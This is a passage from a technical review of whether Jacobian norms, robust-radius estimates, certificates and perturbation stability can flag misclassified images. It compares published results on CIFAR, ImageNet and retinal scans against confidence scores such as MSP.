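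They then trained a network with 16 hidden layers of 20 units each to classify handwritten digits, and it reached an accuracy of 98.88%. The exponents were small or negative in the middle of each digit's cluster and larger between clusters. They measured uncertainty as the entropy of the average prediction of ten networks trained from different starting weights. The error rate on test images and this uncertainty both rose with the exponent.

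This is evidence that a Jacobian measure can track errors input by input, but it is limited. At that accuracy, a network misclassifies only about 112 of the 10,000 test images, and practical networks are far wider than 20 units.

The ridges faded as Storm and colleagues widened their networks. Their explanation is that a very wide network spreads its inputs over so many hidden units that the last layer can separate the classes by itself, so training does little to reshape the earlier layers. As the width grows without limit, the largest singular value becomes the same for every input.

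Zavatone-Veth, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Neural networks learn to magnify areas near decision boundaries*, found a different pattern at practical widths. They measured how much the hidden layers magnify a small volume around each input, which is the product of the singular values. On a task with a wavy boundary, networks with a single hidden layer developed a clearer peak near the boundary with 250 units than with 5 or 20. Their result for infinite width does agree, but it covers only untrained networks with random weights, where the magnification depends on the length of the input vector and not on the task. The two experiments differ in depth, type of unit and measure, so we can't say which difference matters. I would not assume that ridges vanish from every wide network.

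Zavatone-Veth and colleagues also tested ResNet-34, a deep image classifier, on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. They blended pairs of photographs, such as a horse and a frog, and measured the magnification along the way. It was largest near the point where the predicted class changed, and the contrast was strongest in the last layers. The network also magnified regions around incorrect boundaries. This is encouraging for a warning system, because an image just on the wrong side of a boundary would then have high magnification. But most of the evidence comes from blended photographs, which are not natural images. In a more realistic test, ambiguous handwritten digits had a higher average magnification than clean ones. A network trained without labels, using a method called SimCLR, showed no clear pattern.

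### Sensitivity that the classifier ignores

Storm's and Zavatone-Veth's teams both measured hidden layers, and a hidden layer can be sensitive to changes that never reach the prediction. Panahi and colleagues give a small example with two hidden units:

$$h_1 = \tanh(x_1), \qquad h_2 = \tanh\big(2(x_1 - 1)\big)$$

The classifier uses only $h_1$, so its boundary is at $x_1 = 0$. The spectral norm of the hidden layer's Jacobian is 1.01 on the boundary and 2.04 at $x_1 = 1$, well inside one class, because $h_2$ changes quickly there. The part of the Jacobian that affects the prediction falls from 1 to 0.42 over the same distance. An alarm based on the hidden layer's norm would therefore go off inside the class rather than at the boundary.

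The same thing happens in trained networks. Panahi and colleagues trained a small classifier on two interlocking crescents of points, a standard toy problem. At 924 of the 4,813 test points (19%), the hidden layer was more sensitive than at the nearest point on the boundary. Extra training with a penalty on the unused sensitivity cut the number of such points to six, and accuracy stayed at about 97%.

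*Tracking Finite-Time Lyapunov Exponents to Robustify Neural ODEs* (Kuehn and Wöhrer, 2026) reports a similar result on the same toy problem. A neural ODE replaces a stack of layers with a continuous flow that carries each input to its final position. The ridge of large exponents followed the decision boundary but did not fully overlap it, because the exponent left out the last layer.

Versions of the model were also trained with a penalty on large exponents. When the penalty covered the whole flow, the exponents fell almost everywhere, but the last layer compensated and the predictions stayed nearly the same. When it covered only the early part of the flow, the ridge near the centre of the data disappeared, and the model still separated the classes. Two models can thus make almost the same mistakes even when their hidden layers are sensitive in very different places. Measuring the Jacobian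 of the output is therefore a safer way to warn about unreliable predictions.

### Why some errors have tiny norms

The best-known test of the output Jacobian on single images is still the one by Novak and colleagues (2018). In their first experiment, they trained a 20-layer network on handwritten digits and measured the Jacobian norm of its output probabilities along a closed path through three training images of different digits. The norm dropped sharply near each image and was higher in between. Along random paths, which stay far from any real digit, it was uniform.

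They then compared thousands of fully connected networks that classified all or nearly all of their training images correctly. Networks with a larger average norm on test images tended to have a larger gap between training and test accuracy. That result helps in choosing between networks, but it can't identify which of a chosen network's predictions are bad.

They plotted the Jacobian norm against the cross-entropy loss for 1,000 test images from each of four datasets. The loss is $-\log q$, where $q$ is the model's probability for the true class, so it is near zero for confident correct answers and large for confident wrong ones. The images with the highest norms were mostly misclassified, but some misclassified images had norms many orders of magnitude below those of correctly classified images.

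An appendix to the paper explains the pattern. Suppose that all $n$ logits have gradients of about the same length $g$, and ignore the overlap between those gradients. Then approximately

$$\|J_p\|_F \;\geq\; g\,\sqrt{\frac{n}{n-1}}\;q(1-q)$$

The right-hand side is near zero when $q$ is near either 0 or 1. Because it is only a lower bound, a badly wrong prediction may or may not have a small norm, depending on how the model distributes the rest of the probability. The following values use the same assumptions for a ten-class model.

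| Probabilities | Prediction | Loss | Norm, as a multiple of $g$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9999 on the true class, 0.0001 on one other | Right | 0.0001 | 0.0002 |
| 0.9 on the true class, 0.1 on one other | Right | 0.11 | 0.18 |
| 0.45 on the true class, 0.55 on one other | Wrong | 0.80 | 0.50 |
| 0.01 on the true class, 0.11 on each of the others | Wrong | 4.6 | 0.31 |
| 0.0001 on the true class, 0.9999 on one other | Wrong | 9.2 | 0.0002 |

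The confident error in the bottom row has a norm 900 times smaller than the correct but low-confidence prediction in the second row. Its norm is exactly the same as that of the confident correct prediction in the top row, because the calculation doesn't use the true label. The norm is small in both cases because softmax saturates. Once one probability is close to 1, even a sizeable change in the logits barely changes the output.

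The fourth row shows a different kind of error. The model gives the true class almost no probability but spreads the rest evenly among the other classes, so small changes to the input can still shift its probabilities. Novak and colleagues derived a separate formula for this case, which shows that the norm levels off at about $0.31g$ however large the loss becomes. The norm therefore reflects how evenly the model spreads its probability across classes, and two errors with equally large losses can have very different norms.

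Switching to logits removes the saturation, but in these networks the logit norm was the worse predictor of test performance. Novak and colleagues also trained networks with squared error instead of cross-entropy, and saw a similar but noisier relationship between norm and loss.

They called the Jacobian norm promising for confidence estimation. That seems fair for the top of the ranking, where the networks misclassified most of the images. Their plots don't support treating a low norm as a sign that a prediction is safe. Like Storm and colleagues, they tested fully connected networks on small images, and these networks are very different from the image models in use today.

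### How far the Jacobian can see in modern image models

In the Gaussian case, sensitivity peaks at the boundary and falls off smoothly, so it is still raised at inputs some distance away. In modern image models, it appears to vary much less smoothly. *How Local Is Local Enough?* (Szymkowiak, Bartkowiak and colleagues, 2026) tested seven trained encoders, which are networks that turn an image into a list of features for a classifier or another system to use. The seven included ResNet-50 and two widely used transformer models, DINOv2 and CLIP.

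For each of 1,000 ImageNet photographs, the researchers took steps of increasing size and compared the actual change in the features with the change that the Jacobian predicts. They recorded the step size at which the two first differed by more than about 10%, in average squared length or in direction. They measured step size in gray levels, where one gray level is a change of 1 in a pixel value on the usual scale from 0 to 255.

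For random noise, the median limit below which the Jacobian describes the model accurately ranged from 0.05 gray levels for CLIP to 0.31 for DINOv2. Rounding pixel values to whole numbers introduces an error of about 0.29 gray levels, so for six of the seven encoders, the rounding in an ordinary image file exceeds the limit for a typical photograph.

Beyond that range, the error depends on the direction of the step. As random noise increased, the features at first moved further than predicted. The ratio of the actual to the predicted squared change peaked at 1.3 for ResNet-50 and 8 for CLIP. With larger noise, the features moved less than predicted.

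Along the most sensitive direction, by contrast, a change of roughly one gray level moved the features at most 18% as far as the largest singular value predicts, and only about 2% as far in CLIP. Here the spectral norm, which is supposed to describe the worst case, measures a steep slope that flattens out almost at once.

A small Jacobian norm can also mislead. Adversarial training makes a network more stable by training it on deliberately altered images. In the most heavily adversarially trained ResNet-50, the predicted squared change was about 1,700 times smaller than in the ordinary version, but the range over which the prediction held stayed at about 0.2 gray levels. At 37 gray levels, the network's features moved about 26 times as far as its Jacobian predicted.

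The norm may still be a good warning score for these models. Szymkowiak and colleagues did not compare the norms with errors, and they mostly measured features rather than class probabilities. The norm could also rank inputs well even if it poorly predicts the effect of a larger step. But the results weaken the reason for expecting it to work, which is that a steep slope at the input means a nearby input gets a different answer. If the slope changes within a fraction of a gray level, it contains little direct information about a boundary several gray levels away. This strengthens the case for using a finite difference with a realistic step.

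A different gradient-based score does separate correct from incorrect predictions on average. The score, from *Neural Uncertainty Principle* (2026), is the cosine of the angle between an image and the gradient at that image.

*Neural Uncertainty Principle* (2026) reports that, on average, this cosine fell towards zero during training for correctly classified images and stayed higher for misclassified ones. The cosine ignores the length of the gradient, so the finding is not evidence about the Jacobian norm. The averages also don't show how much the two groups overlap, which a warning for single images depends on.

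### Errors far from any boundary

An alarm based on local sensitivity can catch a blurred 4 that the model has narrowly taken for a 9, but not a 4 that the model places in the middle of the 9s. Storm and colleagues measured local sensitivity with an exponent, which they tracked as they altered an image of a 9 in small steps so that the network would read it as a 4. The exponent was small at first, rose as the image approached the boundary, and fell again on the other side. An attacker who stops just past the boundary therefore leaves an image with a large exponent, but can lower it by altering the image further.

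Even a modest share of such errors makes a warning score much less useful. Suppose a model makes 100 errors, of which 70 lie near a boundary and have high norms, while 30 lie deep inside the wrong region and have norms distributed like those of correct predictions. If each of the 70 scores higher than 95% of the correct predictions, the AUROC is 0.815, which looks respectable. But to catch 95 of the 100 errors, an operator has to catch at least 25 of the 30 deep ones, which requires a threshold low enough to flag about 83% of the correct predictions too.

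Kalita and Singh found that wrong labels on retinal scans were as stable as correct ones, which shows that deep errors occur in practice. Deep errors may also be the ones that different models share. *What Paired Evaluations Reveal under Visual Perturbations* (2026) looked at images that a model had misclassified and checked whether the model gave the same wrong answer after a visual change. The mistake persisted 61% of the time when at least three-quarters of the models from other families shared it, and 27% of the time when at most a quarter did. In a second test setting, the figures were 19% and 6%.

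The comparison doesn't control for confidence, so shared mistakes may persist simply because models make them more confidently. Either way, the mistakes that small changes fail to expose are often ones a second model would repeat, so a monitor may not catch them by asking another model either.

Confident errors are hard to detect with other scores too. When *RAT* (2025) restricted its tests to high-confidence predictions, every score became worse at separating correct predictions from incorrect ones. The smallest decline was for the robust radius, which is the size of the smallest input change that flips the prediction.

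## How small a change would flip the prediction?

A prediction flips only when another class's score exceeds that of the predicted class, so the size of the input change needed depends on the margin as well as on how fast the scores change. In the two-class Gaussian case from earlier sections, the ideal classifier's logits change at the same rate everywhere, so the distance to the boundary varies only with the margin.

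The margin isn't enough by itself either. *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026), a tutorial on networks with limited sensitivity, plots the margin of an ordinary image classifier around one small photograph. The margin at the photograph is 10.2, which looks safe, but it falls to zero within a distance of about 0.07.

The robust radius takes both into account.

### Margin divided by slope

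Let $g_j(x) = z_y(x) - z_j(x)$ be the lead of the predicted class $y$ over another class $j$. Linearization gives

$$g_j(x+\delta) \approx g_j(x) + \nabla g_j(x)\cdot\delta$$

Class $j$ catches up when the right-hand side reaches zero, so the step must satisfy $\nabla g_j \cdot \delta = -g_j$. A dot product is never larger than the product of the two lengths, so the step must be at least $g_j / \|\nabla g_j\|_2$ long. A step straight against the gradient has exactly this length:

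$$\delta = -\frac{g_j}{\|\nabla g_j\|_2^2}\,\nabla g_j, \qquad \|\delta\|_2 = \frac{g_j(x)}{\|\nabla g_j(x)\|_2}$$

Suppose an input has a margin of 1.2, and the gradient of the margin is $(3, 4)$, which has length 5. The estimated distance to the boundary is $1.2/5 = 0.24$, and the estimated step to reach it is $(-0.144, -0.192)$. A second input with the same gradient but a margin of 6 has an estimated distance of 1.2. A monitor that used only the gradient would give both inputs the same score, although the second is an estimated five times as far from the boundary.

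With several classes, the estimate is the smallest of these distances, and the class with the second-highest score doesn't always have the nearest boundary. If class B trails the top score by 1 and the gradient of that gap has length 2, its boundary is about 0.5 away. The boundary for a class C that trails by 2 with a gradient of length 10 is closer, at about 0.2.

*Evading classifiers in discrete domains with provable optimality guarantees* (2018) derives the same ratio for other norms. If a change is measured by the largest change to any one input, the margin is divided by the sum of the absolute values of the gradient's entries. For the gradient $(3, 4)$ and a margin of 1.2, that gives $1.2/7 \approx 0.17$.

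Input directions that raise all the logits equally increase the Jacobian norm of the logits but don't affect this ratio. Multiplying all the logits by ten doesn't change the ratio either, because the margin and its gradient both grow tenfold.

### When the straight line is wrong

The estimate assumes that the slope stays the same all the way to the boundary. Let $t$ be the distance travelled in the steepest direction, and suppose the margin is really

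$$1.2 - 5t - 20t^2$$

The slope at the start is still 5, so the estimate is still 0.24, but the margin falls faster and faster and reaches zero at $t = 0.15$. If the last term is $+5t^2$ instead, the fall slows and the margin reaches zero only at $t = 0.4$. With $+6t^2$, it never reaches zero in this direction. The first case is the dangerous one for a warning system, because the estimate makes the input look safer than it is.

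ReLU networks are linear within small regions, so the estimate is sometimes exact. *Provable Robustness of ReLU networks via Maximization of Linear Regions* (2018) proves that the estimate equals the true robust radius whenever the estimated boundary is no farther than the edge of the region containing the input. Large image models may rarely meet this condition. In tests by Szymkowiak and colleagues, the Jacobian described most encoders accurately only for changes smaller than the rounding in an image file.

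Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard (2015), in *DeepFool*, deal with curvature by repeating the estimate:

1. At the current point, compute the lead over every other class and the gradient of each lead.
2. Pick the class with the smallest estimated distance, and step to where the straight-line approximation puts its boundary.
3. If the label hasn't changed, repeat from the new point.
4. Add up the steps and lengthen the total by 2%, so that it ends just across the boundary.

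On the curve $1.2 - 5t + 5t^2$, the running total goes 0.24, 0.35, 0.39, 0.40, and 0.40 is the right answer. On GoogLeNet, an ImageNet classifier, the changes that DeepFool found averaged 0.19% of the length of the image. A method that takes one step along the sign of the gradient needed changes about 25 times as large.

DeepFool finds a change that actually flips the prediction, so the true radius can't be much larger than the size of that change, but it can be smaller. *Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack* (2019) notes that each DeepFool step moves towards the boundary without regard to the original input, so the path usually ends further from that input than necessary. The paper's method, FAB, pulls its steps back towards the original input.

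### Faster estimates for a monitor

Both methods are slow because they are designed to measure robustness accurately, but a warning score only has to rank inputs well. *RAT*, by Yan and Weng, proposes two faster estimates of the radius, measured by the largest change to any one pixel value. Both search along a single line. Its direction $d$ is the sign of each entry in the gradient of the cross-entropy loss, with the model's own prediction as the label, so every pixel value moves up or down by the same amount.

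RR-BS finds the boundary along this line by binary search:

1. Run one backward pass to get $d$.
2. Move the input along $d$, doubling the distance until the label changes.
3. Try the midpoint between the longest step that kept the label and the shortest one that changed it. Repeat until 25 forward passes have been used up.

RR-Fast replaces the search with a straight-line estimate:

1. Get $d$ in the same way, then run the model on $x$ and on $x + 0.01d$.
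2. Divide the change in each logit by 0.01 to get its slope $s_i$ along the line.
3. For each class that is catching up with the predicted class $y$, compute the distance at which it draws level, $t_i = (z_y - z_i)/(s_i - s_y)$.
4. Report the smallest $t_i$.

(The paper prints the denominator with the opposite sign. Taken literally, its formula would discard exactly the classes that are catching up.)

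RR-Fast needs one backward and two forward passes. Its step of 0.01 is about eleven times the median radius of correct predictions in one of the paper's tests, so its slopes can be averages over a distance reaching well past the decision boundary.

In Yan and Weng's speed test on CIFAR-10, FAB processed 17.7 images per second, RR-BS 59.6 and RR-Fast 825, which they report as speed-ups of 3.37 and 46.5 times over FAB. DeepFool processed only 6 images per second. All four methods had an AUROC between 0.957 and 0.963 for detecting errors, so computing the radius precisely brought little benefit. MSP processed 952 images per second, only slightly more than RR-Fast, but the paper's version of MSP adjusts the input first, which takes a backward pass that plain MSP doesn't need.

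### Does the radius find the errors?

Yan and Weng compared the radius with three scores based on the model's probabilities, which were maximum softmax probability (MSP), ODIN and DOCTOR. ODIN rescales the logits before the softmax, and DOCTOR applies a different formula to the probabilities. All three used a small input adjustment tuned on held-out images.

Each cell below gives the AUROC, followed by the false-alarm rate when the score catches 95% of errors. The last two columns are for networks trained with the paper's own method, radius-aware training (RAT), and use the radius from RR-BS.

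| Data and network | MSP | ODIN | DOCTOR | MSP, with RAT | Radius, with RAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet-28 | 0.898 (59%) | 0.913 (53%) | 0.887 (91%) | 0.937 (34%) | 0.959 (14%) |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-110 | 0.924 (38%) | 0.926 (54%) | 0.919 (81%) | 0.941 (20%) | 0.948 (17%) |
| CIFAR-100, WideResNet-28 | 0.867 (52%) | 0.873 (46%) | 0.871 (51%) | 0.894 (36%) | 0.893 (34%) |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-110 | 0.846 (56%) | 0.851 (48%) | 0.850 (49%) | 0.869 (45%) | 0.864 (44%) |
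| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | 0.864 (46%) | 0.864 (46%) | 0.864 (46%) | 0.868 (47%) | 0.847 (53%) |

The fair comparison is between the last two columns, which use the same network and differ only in the score. There the radius is clearly better than MSP on CIFAR-10, nearly level with it on CIFAR-100, and worse on ImageNet, where it is also worse than MSP on the ordinary network. The radius easily beats the first three columns on both CIFAR datasets, but those columns use a different network as well as different scores. The paper claims that its method beats every confidence score in every setting, which isn't true of the radius.

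The false-alarm rates are also noisy. For MSP on the first RAT-trained network, the standard deviation across three runs was 20 percentage points. An accuracy of 97.6% on 8,000 test images leaves only about 190 errors, so the threshold for catching 95% of them depends on the ten or so that are hardest to detect.

The radius did well on an ordinary WideResNet-28 for CIFAR-10, with an AUROC of 0.926 compared with 0.898 for MSP. ODIN had a lower AUROC (0.913) than the radius but a better area under the risk-coverage curve. Yan and Weng also tuned the scores on clean images and then tested them on images with 15 kinds of corruption, such as noise and blur. Their method beat the baselines on all 15 kinds.

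### Larger radii don't necessarily help

Making a model more robust might make its errors easier to spot. Yan and Weng tested this by adversarially training a ResNet-18. They also tried the reverse, altering each training image to make it easier to classify. The radii are in units of $10^{-4}$.

| Training | Median radius, correct | Median radius, wrong | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 8.91 | 1.67 | 0.829 |
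| Adversarial | 33.38 | 4.91 | 0.825 |
| Reversed | 2.49 | 0.45 | 0.825 |

Adversarial training roughly quadrupled the radius of correct predictions and tripled that of wrong ones, but the AUROC barely changed. The AUROC depends only on how the radii rank, so it would stay the same if every radius grew by the same factor. A more robust model is therefore not necessarily easier to monitor. An operator who kept the old threshold after such training would miss many more errors, because most wrong predictions would now have radii above it.

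Radius-aware training therefore treats right and wrong predictions differently. For each training image it adds a second term to the usual loss $\ell$:

$$\ell(x) + \begin{cases} \max_{x'} \ell(x') & \text{if the prediction is right} \\ \min_{x'} \ell(x') & \text{if the prediction is wrong} \end{cases}$$

$x'$ ranges over images that differ from $x$ by at most 0.001 in any pixel value. The first case is ordinary adversarial training, which pushes the boundary away from images the model gets right. The second case puts little or no penalty on a mistake that a tiny change would correct, so the remaining errors should lie close to the boundary.

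The evidence that this distinction matters is weak. On the WideResNet-28, the AUROC of the radius was 0.926 with ordinary training, 0.955 with adversarial training, 0.950 with the reversed version and 0.959 with RAT. Plain adversarial training gave most of the benefit, which conflicts with the result on the ResNet-18. RAT's further gain of 0.004 is smaller than the variation between runs. The gain may be small because a network soon classifies most of its training images correctly, so the second case rarely applies.

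RAT also uses Mixup, a standard technique that blends pairs of training images. On this network, Mixup alone raised the AUROC of MSP from 0.898 to 0.934, close to RAT's 0.937. But on the ResNet-110, Mixup alone lowered it, so Mixup doesn't explain all of RAT's gains.

### From an estimate to a guarantee

None of these estimates rules out a smaller change that also flips the prediction. A certificate does. Like CLEVER, it divides the margin by a limit on how fast the margin can fall, but the limit has to hold at every point and not only at sampled ones. If $L$ is a Lipschitz constant for the logits, the lead of one class over another can change by at most $\sqrt{2}\,L$ per unit of distance, because one logit can fall while the other rises. No change shorter than

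$$\frac{\text{margin}}{\sqrt{2}\,L}$$

can flip the prediction. This is the linear estimate again, except that a bound on the slope everywhere replaces the slope at $x$. In the example where the margin fell faster and faster, the slope had reached 11 by the time the margin was zero. Dividing 1.2 by 11 gives 0.11, which is safely below the true distance of 0.15, whereas the linear estimate was 0.24.

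A certificate gives a lower bound on the radius, and a successful attack gives an upper bound. *LiST* (2026) combines them to get lower and upper bounds on the share of test images on which a model is both right and robust.

A certificate shows that a prediction is stable, not that it is correct. Brau and colleagues note that if a model is confidently wrong at a certified input, it will remain wrong throughout the certified neighbourhood.

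### Networks that abstain

Leino, Wang and Fredrikson (2021), in *Globally-Robust Neural Networks*, build the check into the classifier. Their GloRo Nets have one extra output, which stands for "not certified". If $K_i$ bounds how fast logit $i$ can change and $\varepsilon$ is the radius to guarantee, the extra output is

$$z_\perp = \max_{i \neq y}\left\{ z_i + (K_i + K_y)\,\varepsilon \right\}$$

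The extra output $z_\perp$ is the highest score another class could reach, relative to the predicted class, after the worst possible change of size $\varepsilon$. If $z_\perp$ is the highest score, the network abstains. For example, suppose the top two logits are 4 and 2.5 and both bounds are 2. At $\varepsilon = 0.3$, the extra output is 3.7, so the network keeps its prediction. At $\varepsilon = 0.5$, it is 4.5, so the network abstains.

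Training needs no special procedure. The extra class is never the right answer, so the usual loss penalizes the network whenever it abstains, and the network learns to be accurate and less steep. For an ordinary CIFAR-10 network, the upper bound on the Lipschitz constant was more than ten million, which would make any certificate too small to be useful. The bound for the GloRo Net was 15.8.

On CIFAR-10, the GloRo Net classified 77.0% of test images correctly, and 58.4% were both classified correctly and certified at a radius of 36/255 (about 0.14). An alarm that flagged every prediction without a certificate would therefore have a false-alarm rate of 24% among correct predictions. Certified accuracy counts only correct predictions, so it doesn't measure how many errors also receive a certificate, which is the most important figure for evaluating a monitor.

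If the same constant $L$ applies to every input, the certificate is the margin divided by a fixed number, so it ranks inputs exactly as the margin does and ignores the sensitivity of the individual input. But Leino and colleagues prove that for any finite set of inputs that local constants can certify, some other network certifies all of them with one global constant. They add that training may not find that network.

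This approach doesn't suit transformers, the architecture used in most of today's language models and many image models. Brau and colleagues explain that standard attention, the operation that combines information from different parts of the input, has no finite Lipschitz constant. They know of no transformer with certificates as large as those of convolutional networks.

### Certificates from random noise

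Randomized smoothing works with any classifier, including a transformer, and doesn't require a bound on its slope. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, define a new classifier that adds Gaussian noise to the input many times and returns the most common label. If the most common label has probability $p_A$ under noise of standard deviation $\sigma$, and the next has $p_B$, the new classifier can't change its answer within a radius of

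$$R = \frac{\sigma}{2}\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \Phi^{-1}(p_B)\right)$$

where $\Phi^{-1}$ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations. With $\sigma = 0.5$ and two classes, a 99% majority gives a radius of 1.16 and an 80% majority gives 0.42. Brau and colleagues show that this is a Lipschitz certificate too. After the conversion by $\Phi^{-1}$, the smoothed probabilities can't change faster than $1/\sigma$ per unit of distance, however steep the original model is.

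We can't compute the probabilities exactly, so the procedure estimates them:

1. Classify 100 noisy copies of the input to guess the most common label.
2. Classify 100,000 more, and calculate a lower limit for $p_A$ that holds with 99.9% confidence.
3. If the limit is above one half, return the label and the radius $\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p_A)$. Otherwise abstain.

Getting a label with a radius took 110 seconds per image for a ResNet-50 on ImageNet. Getting only a label took 0.15 seconds with 100 noisy copies, and the classifier abstained on 12% of images because the vote was too close to call. It abstained on 4% with 1,000 copies and on 1% with 10,000. Abstention depends heavily on the number of copies, so it is a poor measure of a prediction's reliability. The size of the majority is more informative.

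The guarantee covers only the smoothed classifier. An operator who runs smoothing alongside the original model but uses the original model's answers gets a stability score, but no certificate for those answers.

### What certificates cost now

According to *Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification* (2026), smoothing and Lipschitz networks give the best certified results for changes measured by Euclidean length. In *LipNeXt*, Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026) scaled the Lipschitz approach to two billion parameters. The table compares their best networks with the 2019 smoothing results.

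| Method and data | Radius | Accuracy | Certified accuracy | Model runs per certificate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LipNeXt, CIFAR-10 with synthetic training images | 0.14 | 92.7% | 81.7% | 1 |
| LipNeXt, ImageNet | 0.14 | 57.0% | 41.2% | 1 |
| LipNeXt, ImageNet | 1 | 41.0% | 22.4% | 1 |
| Smoothing, ImageNet | 0.5 | 67% | 49% | about 100,000 |
| Smoothing, ImageNet | 1 | 57% | 37% | about 100,000 |

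At a radius of 1 on ImageNet, a smoothing method from 2019 still certifies far more images than the newest Lipschitz network, but it requires enormously more computation. On CIFAR-10, Leino and colleagues certified the whole test set in 0.4 seconds, while smoothing took more than ten hours. Hu and colleagues also object that smoothing can certify a prediction that isn't robust. The chance is usually below 0.1%, but they consider that too high for security-critical uses.

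Lipschitz networks are less accurate than ordinary ones. The ordinary ResNet-50 that Yan and Weng tested on ImageNet was right 76% of the time, compared with 57% for the larger LipNeXt network at the smaller radius. An operator who wanted certificates only as a warning would have to accept many more errors to get them. Even then, 28% of the LipNeXt network's correct predictions had no certificate.

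The radii are also small. A change of length 0.14, spread evenly over the 150,528 values of an ImageNet picture, alters each value by about a tenth of a gray level. Rounding pixel values to whole numbers makes a change about 0.44 long, so this certificate doesn't cover the rounding in an image file. Most changes of that size are harmless because they don't point in the worst direction, but the certificate doesn't guarantee this. Cohen and colleagues calculate that, within a radius of 1, an attacker could change 1,000 pixels by 8 gray levels each.

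A certificate can be wrong if the program that computes it has errors. Brau and colleagues describe a formal check of the original GloRo code that found exploitable flaws. In one demonstration, the code certified 98.42% of a set of handwritten digits at a radius of 1.58, although label-flipping changes existed within that distance. Stopping power iteration early can also cause errors, because it makes $L$ too small and the certified radius too large. Methods that approach the largest singular value from above avoid this.

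## Does sensitivity add anything to the model's own confidence?

MSP is available with every prediction, but a sensitivity score requires extra computation. That computation is worthwhile if the score ranks errors better than MSP or improves the ranking when combined with it. To test the second possibility, researchers fit one small model that predicts errors without the new score and another that includes it, then compare the two on examples not used to fit them. *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?* (2026) uses this method. Its simpler model combines the logit margin with the disagreement between altered copies of an image, and its larger model adds a third score.

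Kalita and Singh ran both checks on a finite-step version of sensitivity: whether a label stays the same under mild changes to the image. Their answer was mostly negative, and they proved an inequality that helps explain why.

### Six mild edits

Their edits rotate the image by 2 degrees, raise its brightness by 10%, raise its contrast by 10%, add faint noise, blur it slightly, and recompress it as a JPEG. Label stability is the share of these edits that leave the label unchanged. Their main score, the consistency score, is the average of label stability and one minus the average change in the model's confidence.

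These edits are much larger than the steps a Jacobian describes. Even the faint noise changes a CIFAR-10 image by about 1.7 gray levels per value by the time the image reaches the network, well beyond the range in which Szymkowiak and colleagues found the Jacobian accurate. So the study tests finite differences with realistic steps rather than the Jacobian itself, and these differences may give a better warning.

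Kalita and Singh ran 201 evaluations of 1,000 test images each, with three random seeds per configuration. They used CIFAR-10, two other sets of photographs, and the retinal scans described earlier. In the table, a "frozen" network is one trained on ImageNet whose last layer the researchers replaced and trained for the new task. The table's figures are AUROCs for detecting errors.

| Models | Evaluations | MSP | Margin | Consistency score | Label stability |
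|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen convolutional networks | 48 | 0.876 | 0.874 | 0.819 | 0.700 |
| Frozen transformers | 36 | 0.891 | 0.895 | 0.855 | 0.707 |
| Networks trained fully on CIFAR-10 | 42 | 0.920 | 0.921 | 0.904 | 0.781 |
| Mixed group of 13 frozen networks | 39 | 0.865 | 0.870 | 0.778 | 0.704 |
| Small ensembles of last layers | 36 | 0.854 | – | 0.786 | 0.678 |

MSP outperformed the consistency score in every group. For the frozen convolutional networks, the gap was 0.057 (95% confidence interval 0.043 to 0.073), and the consistency score took 8 to 15 times as long to compute.

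Combining the scores didn't help either. Adding label stability to an error predictor built on MSP and the margin raised its AUROC by 0.001, and adding the change in confidence as well brought the AUROC to 0.001 below that of the original predictor.

Label stability was barely better than chance at identifying errors among confident predictions, where a check beyond the model's own confidence would be most valuable. Among predictions with at least 90% confidence, its AUROC was 0.508, compared with 0.692 for the consistency score and 0.773 for the margin, although each run had only about 15 such errors. The consistency score's AUROC fell from 0.903 to 0.755 as Kalita and Singh raised the strength of the edits through five levels.

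The extra model runs did help when used to average the model's confidence over mirrored and slightly shifted copies of each image. On the networks trained fully on CIFAR-10, this averaging gave an AUROC of 0.939, compared with 0.920 for MSP, but in the mixed group it only matched MSP. Kalita and Singh argue that averaging improves the estimate of the model's probabilities, while counting disagreements gives a second, noisier estimate of them.

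### Why a flip mostly reflects the margin

Let $z$ be the logits for the original image, $z'$ the logits for the edited image, and $\Delta = z' - z$ the displacement. Let $y$ be the predicted class and $\gamma$ its margin. If the edit flips the label, some other class $j$ has caught up with $y$, so $z'_j \geq z'_y$ and

$$0 \;\geq\; z'_y - z'_j \;=\; (z_y - z_j) + (\Delta_y - \Delta_j) \;\geq\; \gamma + \Delta_y - \Delta_j$$

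The last step holds because $y$ originally led every other class by at least $\gamma$. Rearranging gives

$$\gamma \;\leq\; \Delta_j - \Delta_y \;\leq\; |\Delta_j| + |\Delta_y| \;\leq\; \sqrt{2}\,\sqrt{\Delta_j^2 + \Delta_y^2} \;\leq\; \sqrt{2}\,\|\Delta\|_2$$

The third step holds because the sum of two numbers is at most $\sqrt{2}$ times the square root of the sum of their squares. So an edit can flip a label only if the margin is at most $\sqrt{2}$ times the length of the displacement.

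Suppose the logits are 4, 2.5 and 0, which gives a margin of 1.5, and an edit changes them by −0.6, +0.5 and +0.2. The displacement has length 0.81, and $\sqrt{2}$ times that is 1.14, which is less than the margin, so the label can't flip. The new logits are 3.4, 3.0 and 0.2. If the edit had instead lowered the first logit by 0.75 and raised the second by 0.75, the two classes would have tied, and $\sqrt{2}$ times the displacement's length would have equaled the margin.

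The inequality holds for any classifier and for edits of any size, because the proof doesn't use linearization. The same factor of $\sqrt{2}$ appears in Lipschitz certificates, which use a bound on the change instead of the measured change $\Delta$.

Whether a label flips therefore depends on the margin and the displacement. The model's output already contains the margin, so a stability check can add information only through the displacement. Kalita and Singh use this to derive a condition under which stability adds nothing to the logits. Among images that produce the same logits, the edits might displace the logits in the same way for right and wrong predictions. If this is true for every set of logits, no score that uses stability can have a higher AUROC than the best score built from the logits alone. (That best score is the true chance of error given the logits, which MSP only approximates.)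 The two-class identity for the Jacobian norm led to much the same question of whether the log-odds change faster for wrong predictions than for equally confident right ones.

To test the condition, they sorted the images in each of the 84 evaluations of frozen convolutional networks and transformers into ten groups by margin. Within each group, they checked whether images with larger displacements were more often misclassified. The average AUROC was 0.515, and it was above 0.5 in only 37 of the 84 evaluations. At a given margin, then, knowing how far the edits moved the logits barely helped to find errors. This result matters more than the comparison with MSP because it doesn't depend on how they constructed the consistency score.

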